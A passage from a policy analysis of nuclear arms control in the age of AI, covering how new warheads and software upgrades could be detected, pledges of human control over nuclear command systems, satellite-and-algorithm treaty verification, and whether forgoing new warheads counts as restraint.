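New nuclear forces are easier to observe, although some parts are much easier than others. Digging a silo the size of a Minuteman silo removes about 1,100 cubic metres of earth, and satellites can see the spoil heap and the heavy machinery. In 2021, researchers outside government found 320 new silos in China (Korda 2026, *Eyes in the Sky*).

A programme to build a new warhead leaves visible traces, even though the warhead is small and its makers work indoors. Satellites can follow construction at the Savannah River pit plant. Engineers will test the new re-entry shell in flight, and crews will eventually load the weapons onto missiles. American budget documents also give each warhead's name and schedule. Without such documents, outsiders watching China might see a factory and a series of test flights but not learn which warhead they were for.

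The difference in how easily new warheads and software upgrades can be detected is greatest when the warheads need new factories or launchers. A modest change to an old warhead, such as a better fuze, can be almost as hard to detect from outside as a change to software.

### What an agreement could cover

Governments could still limit or monitor several things around the software. The table gives the main candidates.

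| Subject of the agreement | How the other side could check | What a cheat could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers of launchers and deployed warheads | Satellites, exchanges of data, inspections | Stored warheads ready for loading; better software on permitted missiles |
| Pit production | Monitors at factory gates; images of the plants | A small workshop; old pits reused in new warheads |
| Missile tests and large exercises | Advance notice, shared flight data, tracking by radar | Software tested in simulation or on conventional weapons |
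| Rules of conduct | Watching for breaches | Hacking that nobody detects or can attribute |
| Declarations about AI in NC3 | Published policies, briefings, visits to exercises | Almost everything about the software itself |

**Numbers of weapons** remain the most practical thing to limit. A numerical limit also somewhat restricts what software can add, because a planner who finds 100 hidden launchers still needs weapons to hit them. However, New START did not count ordinary conventional weapons such as cruise missiles. If AI let those weapons destroy mobile launchers, a country could increase the threat to its rival's nuclear forces while staying within every nuclear limit.

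A limit on **pit production** would be new, since New START did not cover pits. Monitors could be stationed permanently at plant gates, as at Votkinsk and Magna, but a pit is far smaller than a missile and easier to smuggle out. The more than 15,000 pits stored at Pantex are a bigger loophole, because the United States could put them into thousands of newly built warheads without making any new pits. A limit would be easiest to check where a large plant doesn't exist yet, because a rival could see from space whether construction had stopped.

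**Tests and exercises** reveal what a military has practised. Flight data can show that a missile releases more warheads than before, and naval exercises can show that a country is learning to follow missile submarines. The 1988 notification agreement could be a starting point for wider notice. A country that cheated could develop much of its software without tests or exercises, but it would then have to rely on software it had never tried in realistic conditions. The limits of simulated training data suggest that this would be a real handicap for anyone planning a disarming strike.

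**Rules of conduct** have worked when each side could notice a breach. Since 1972 American and Russian treaties have barred the two countries from interfering with each other's monitoring satellites. Governments could also promise not to hack one another's nuclear command networks, but a breach would be harder to notice than a disabled satellite because an intruder may stay hidden for years. Spies also use many of the same methods as saboteurs.

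The talks on autonomous weapons show how slowly states agree on rules for military AI. According to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), states agreed in November 2026 to keep working towards regulations by 2028 but made no firm commitment to restrict the weapons, and Russia's opposition helped weaken the result.

**Declarations about AI in NC3** are the easiest measure to adopt but the hardest to verify. Specific declarations would be more useful than general ones. For example, a government could state that warning officers always receive readings from at least one sensor that no AI model has processed, and let foreign officers watch an exercise. The government could still cheat by using one procedure for visitors and another in wartime. But officials who signed a false declaration would risk a leak, and the government's own auditors and legislators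 could hold it to what it declared. This oversight would work better in the United States than in countries with no independent auditors.

### Pledges of human control

The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* quotes public commitments that four nuclear-armed states have made about AI and nuclear weapons, and adds demands of its own. American law contains a further commitment. The table compares the key words.

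| Commitment | Key wording | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China, 16 November 2024 | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political statement |
| France and the United Kingdom | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Statement of national policy |
| US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 | "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Statement of policy in domestic law |
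| UN resolution 80/23, 1 December 2025 | "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems" | Recommendation to states |

The American and Chinese wording is the narrowest because it covers only the decision. A government could comply with it while AI filtered every warning and wrote every option, as long as a person made the final choice. The French and British wording also covers actions that inform the decision, which seems to include important parts of the warning process. The General Assembly went further and asked for human control over whole NC3 systems, though it did not define how much control would be enough.

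None of these commitments is binding under international law, and none provides for inspection. The American act says that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of positive human action. It sets no penalty, it does not bar AI from advising the President, and a later Congress could replace it. Presidents Biden and Xi made the 2024 statement. In November 2026, Trump said he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good, which is much vaguer.

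The General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, proposed by Mexico, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* reports that the committee vote was 115 to 8, also with 44 abstentions, and that Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

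The resolution "demands" human control, but General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not create legal duties. The resolution also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies stating that their NC3 systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". These states would tell other states about their policies voluntarily and only as far as national security allowed. The Assembly put the subject on the agenda for its 2026 session.

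France, Britain and the United States voted against a principle they largely accept. The American delegation had objected to a separate resolution on military AI as a step towards "a global governance regime", and the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes its vote on the nuclear text as consistent with that outlook. The text's wider scope may also have mattered, because a government can promise that a President will decide on nuclear use without accepting outside scrutiny of all its communications software.

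The Assembly quoted no comparable pledge from Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) lists uneven commitments, rivalry, and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states among the resolution's limitations.

Even a sincere pledge may be hard to trust in a crisis. Software that recommends a launch one day could trigger one the next, after a change of settings and a new connection, and a rival would see no difference. The pledges are still useful inside a government, because an officer or official can cite them when objecting to a proposed system.

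### Satellites and algorithms as inspectors

AI could also help verify the limits that governments can agree on. Morić, a physicist at Princeton University, and Korda, who tracks nuclear arsenals for the Federation of American Scientists, propose a successor to New START that would need no inspectors on the ground. Previous treaties required each country not to interfere with the other's satellites. Under this proposal, each would also arrange its forces so that satellites could count them. Morić and Korda call these arrangements "cooperative technical means".

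The United States and Russia would first return to the New START limits. They would resume exchanging data on the number, type and location of their weapons, notify each other of changes, and renew the promise not to interfere with each other's satellites. Each could then check the other's declared list against its own satellite images.

The inspecting country would next choose a silo or a submarine in port and give the host a deadline for opening the door or hatch. The host would remove the front cover of a chosen missile and leave the re-entry vehicles in view while a satellite passed, so that the inspecting country could count the warheads. The host would also paint codes on bombers and mobile launchers, though crews could remove the codes from launchers before going on patrol.

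Synthetic aperture radar, which produces images at night and through cloud, would provide much of the routine observation. An algorithm would find the aircraft in each image, classify them and count the nuclear bombers. When the sky cleared, the system would point a sharper optical satellite at the base, and human inspectors would compare the codes on the aircraft with the declared list.

Algorithms could also monitor warhead stores by comparing radar images from successive passes. Fresh tyre tracks alter the radar signal even when they are invisible in an ordinary photograph. The host could make movement easier to detect by laying heavy metal chains across access roads, where passing lorries would shift them, or by placing concrete blocks in front of bunker doors. If the software flagged unusual activity, inspectors could look more closely and ask for an explanation.

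Satellite images can show how many re-entry vehicles there are but not whether they contain nuclear warheads, so the count is only an upper limit on the number of warheads. The country being monitored could also put an inflatable missile in an empty silo or a cover over a loaded one. The best commercial images show details as small as about 30 centimetres. In one image of a submarine with open hatches, Morić and Korda could not tell whether they were looking at missile canisters or protective seals. At least some American military satellites produce images about three times as sharp.

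Satellites can also miss a missile being loaded if they pass too rarely. A Sandia study from 2000 estimated that loading a large Russian missile into its silo took about 12 hours. A satellite that passed once a day would miss about half of these operations if they began at random times. But orbits are predictable, so a country that wanted to cheat could do all its loading between passes. Satellites would have to pass more often than every 12 hours to prevent this. Simulations cited by Morić and Korda suggest that commercial satellites already do.

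Algorithms add errors of their own. In an invented example, a country has 60 bombers in the open and the software misses each one 5 per cent of the time. It will count 57 on average, but results from about 54 to 60 will be common, so a single pass would not reveal one or two extra bombers. Averaging 25 independent passes would bring the result to within about one bomber of 57, and inspectors who knew the error rate could correct for the missed bombers. But averaging removes only random errors. A bomber always kept in a hangar or a dummy always left outside distorts every count in the same way.

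Human review can catch false alarms before they become diplomatic accusations. It is less useful for finding missed violations if analysts examine only the images the software has flagged, so they would also need to check a random sample of the others.

Morić and Korda accept that their system could not detect every small violation. They argue that large-scale cheating would require so much activity for so long that satellites would eventually detect it. This argument is convincing for silos and bombers, and the State Department's confidence in 2025 supports it. It is less convincing for stored warheads, since Morić and Korda write that satellites cannot yet regularly observe warhead transfers. They expect confidence in remote monitoring to approach that of New START in the long run, but nobody has tried the complete system.

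Verification by satellites and algorithms would need a good deal of cooperation, starting with a return to limits that have now lapsed. A political agreement without ratification would be easier to reach, and Morić and Korda hope that China might eventually join one. But China might worry that the satellites and algorithms used to count its mobile launchers at their bases could also help the United States target them. Removing the launchers' markings before a patrol would protect them in the field, but the inspecting country would still gain years of labelled images on which to train its targeting software.

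Remote monitoring would also not solve the main problem with AI upgrades. It could confirm that a country had 400 missiles but not show what software planned their use.

### The disarmament duty and the test ban

Two global treaties affect the choice between new warheads and upgrades. One is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its Article VI requires all parties, including the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain, to pursue negotiations in good faith on disarmament and on "cessation of the nuclear arms race at an early date". India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

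Article VI is binding, but it does not prohibit modernisation, mention particular warheads or set a deadline. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that governments must conclude disarmament negotiations, not only take part in them. Using AI to refurbish a warhead is therefore not a breach in itself. A government that refused to negotiate would be open to the same criticism whether it refurbished a warhead or cancelled a new one, because cancelling a warhead does not fulfil the duty to negotiate.

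The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban nuclear explosions of any size. It has not entered into force because several of the 44 named states that must ratify it have not done so. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. An international network already monitors for explosions with seismic and other sensors, but a state might still hide a very small one, particularly in a large underground cavity.

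The test-ban treaty does not restrict computer simulation, so AI can help engineers maintain old warheads or design new ones without test explosions. Unfamiliar designs put the ban at greater risk, because engineers who doubted a simulation might ask for a real test.

That risk has become less hypothetical. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, notes that Trump ordered the Pentagon in 2025 to resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with China and Russia, and that a senior State Department official has not ruled out a full-scale underground test. If the United States tested, others would probably follow. The United States has already conducted about 1,000 tests, and countries that have conducted fewer might learn more from each new one.

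### Would forgoing new warheads count as restraint?

If the United States cancelled the W87-1 and W93, kept its existing warheads and spent part of the money on AI, supporters could fairly call this restraint. The cancellations would reduce the immediate need for new pits and end two programmes that might one day create pressure to test. Rivals could confirm much of the change from budgets, construction sites and the absence of flight tests. It would also be slow to reverse, since restarting a warhead programme takes years. Non-nuclear states that have waited decades for progress under Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty could point to two specific programmes that a nuclear power had given up.

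Critics could reply that the United States had kept the upgrades nobody could inspect and given up only the visible ones. If AI made old warheads more accurate or found more of Russia's and China's mobile missiles, the threat to those countries would grow even though the number of warheads stayed the same. A rival might reasonably conclude that the United States was still competing by a different method. The W76-1 life extension is a good precedent for the critics' argument.

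Both answers can be right, because they concern different upgrades. Software that predicts when a cable will fail or keeps a radio link open is compatible with restraint, but software that searches for mobile launchers is not. The Obama administration's 2010 promise would be a useful standard, since it ruled out new military capabilities as well as new warheads. However, outsiders could check for new warheads far more easily than for new capabilities.

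A government could make the promise more believable by tying it to steps its rivals can see, such as capping its deployed warheads, halting work on the second pit plant and giving notice of exercises in tracking missile submarines. These steps would limit what the country could do with better targeting software and would make it give something up if the promise were false, but they would not prove that the software had stayed the same.
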